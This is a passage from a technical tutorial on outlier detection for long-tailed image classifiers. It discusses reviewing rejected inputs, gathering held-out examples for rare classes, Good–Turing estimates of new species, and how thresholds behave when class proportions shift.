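If a person reviews the rejected inputs, they need to see the p-values for each class as well as the "outlier" label, because the p-values show which known classes are closest. A rejected input whose nearest class is rare deserves particular attention because it may well be a false alarm.

Protecting rare classes usually adds little work for reviewers. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 inputs belong to head classes and 500 to tail classes. A false-alarm rate of 5% produces 475 reviews from the head and 25 from the tail. If reviewers can't handle 500 cases, lowering the head rate to 2% removes 285 of them, though the detector will miss more outliers. Automatically rejecting every tail input would remove only 25 reviews and lose those classes entirely.

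Some accepted inputs also deserve review because their decisions could easily flip, but the detection score does not reliably identify them. Lee and Kang set aside up to half of all inputs, starting with the highest scores. On DermaMNIST, doing this with the Mahalanobis distance left decisions about 13% less stable on average than setting inputs aside at random. Energy improved stability by 14% there but made it slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Dividing the score's distance from the threshold by the estimated standard deviation identifies borderline decisions more directly.

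#### Collecting more rare examples

Reviewers will find members of rare classes among the rejected inputs. These are valuable for training because the model handled them badly, but they shouldn't go straight into the held-out set. All of them had outlier-like scores, so adding them would make the rare classes look more varied than they are. The threshold would then be too lenient, and the detector would accept more outliers.

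Held-out examples should instead come from a random sample of everything the system receives, including what it accepts. If trucks make up 0.4% of inputs, as in the CIFAR10-LT training set, finding 19 trucks requires labelling about 4,700 random inputs on average. Photographing trucks deliberately may take less work, but the photographs need to resemble those the system will receive.

Repeated outliers of the same kind may justify a new class. The new class also needs held-out examples. With fewer than 19, a 5% rule will accept everything, so the class should start with a level above 5% or in a pooled group.

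In some applications, unseen classes are a normal part of the data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats new labels this way and connects its test for them to the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates how often new species will appear. The estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once divided by the number of labelled inputs. If a random sample of 10,000 wildlife photographs includes 30 species with one photograph each, about 0.3% of further photographs should show a species missing from the sample. Finding far fewer such photographs among those the detector rejects would suggest that it is accepting new species as known ones. The estimate doesn't cover other outliers, such as pictures of vehicles.

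### When class frequencies change

A global threshold needs checking whenever the mix of classes changes. In the earlier example, with false-alarm rates of 2%, 10% and 50% for head, medium and tail classes, the overall rate was 3.2% when tail classes made up 1% of inputs. If their share rises to 10% and the head share falls to 81%, the overall rate becomes 7.5%, although the detector hasn't changed. Raising the threshold could restore the old overall rate, but it would also let in more outliers.

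Guarrera and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each predicted class kept false-alarm rates nearly constant when they varied the class shares in CIFAR-10. Their classifier makes few mistakes, so almost all inputs it assigns to a class belong to that class. But when a model is trained on long-tailed data, the inputs it classifies as automobiles may include many trucks, and the false-alarm rate for that predicted class will change if trucks become more common.

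The rule that tests every class doesn't need new thresholds when only the class proportions change, because its limit holds for each class separately. A limit on the average over classes also still holds if the class weights stay the same. Both need new held-out examples if the classes start to look different, such as when a hospital replaces a scanner. Retraining the network or recomputing the class means changes the scores, so every threshold has to be set again.

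#### Estimating the new class shares

Counting predicted labels tracks class shares unreliably because the classifier mistakes rare classes for common ones and gives every outlier a known label. Guan and Tibshirani correct for both errors. For each class, they find a region of typical members and count the examples of every known class that fall in it. They then count the new inputs in each region and solve for the class shares.

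Suppose the airplane region contains 80% of airplanes and 2% of trucks, and the truck region contains 1% of airplanes and 80% of trucks. Of the new inputs, 72.1% fall in the airplane region and 4.9% in the truck region. With $a$ and $b$ as the new shares of airplanes and trucks,

$$0.80a + 0.02b = 0.721, \qquad 0.01a + 0.80b = 0.049$$

The solution is 90% airplanes and 5% trucks, which leaves 5% outliers. Ignoring the airplanes in the truck region would give 6.1% trucks.

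The method assumes that no outliers fall in the regions of typical members, so buses that look like ordinary trucks would count as trucks. The truck figures would also be uncertain if they came from only a few held-out images. Before resetting a threshold based on such an estimate, it is worth labelling a random sample of recent inputs to check whether trucks have really become more common.
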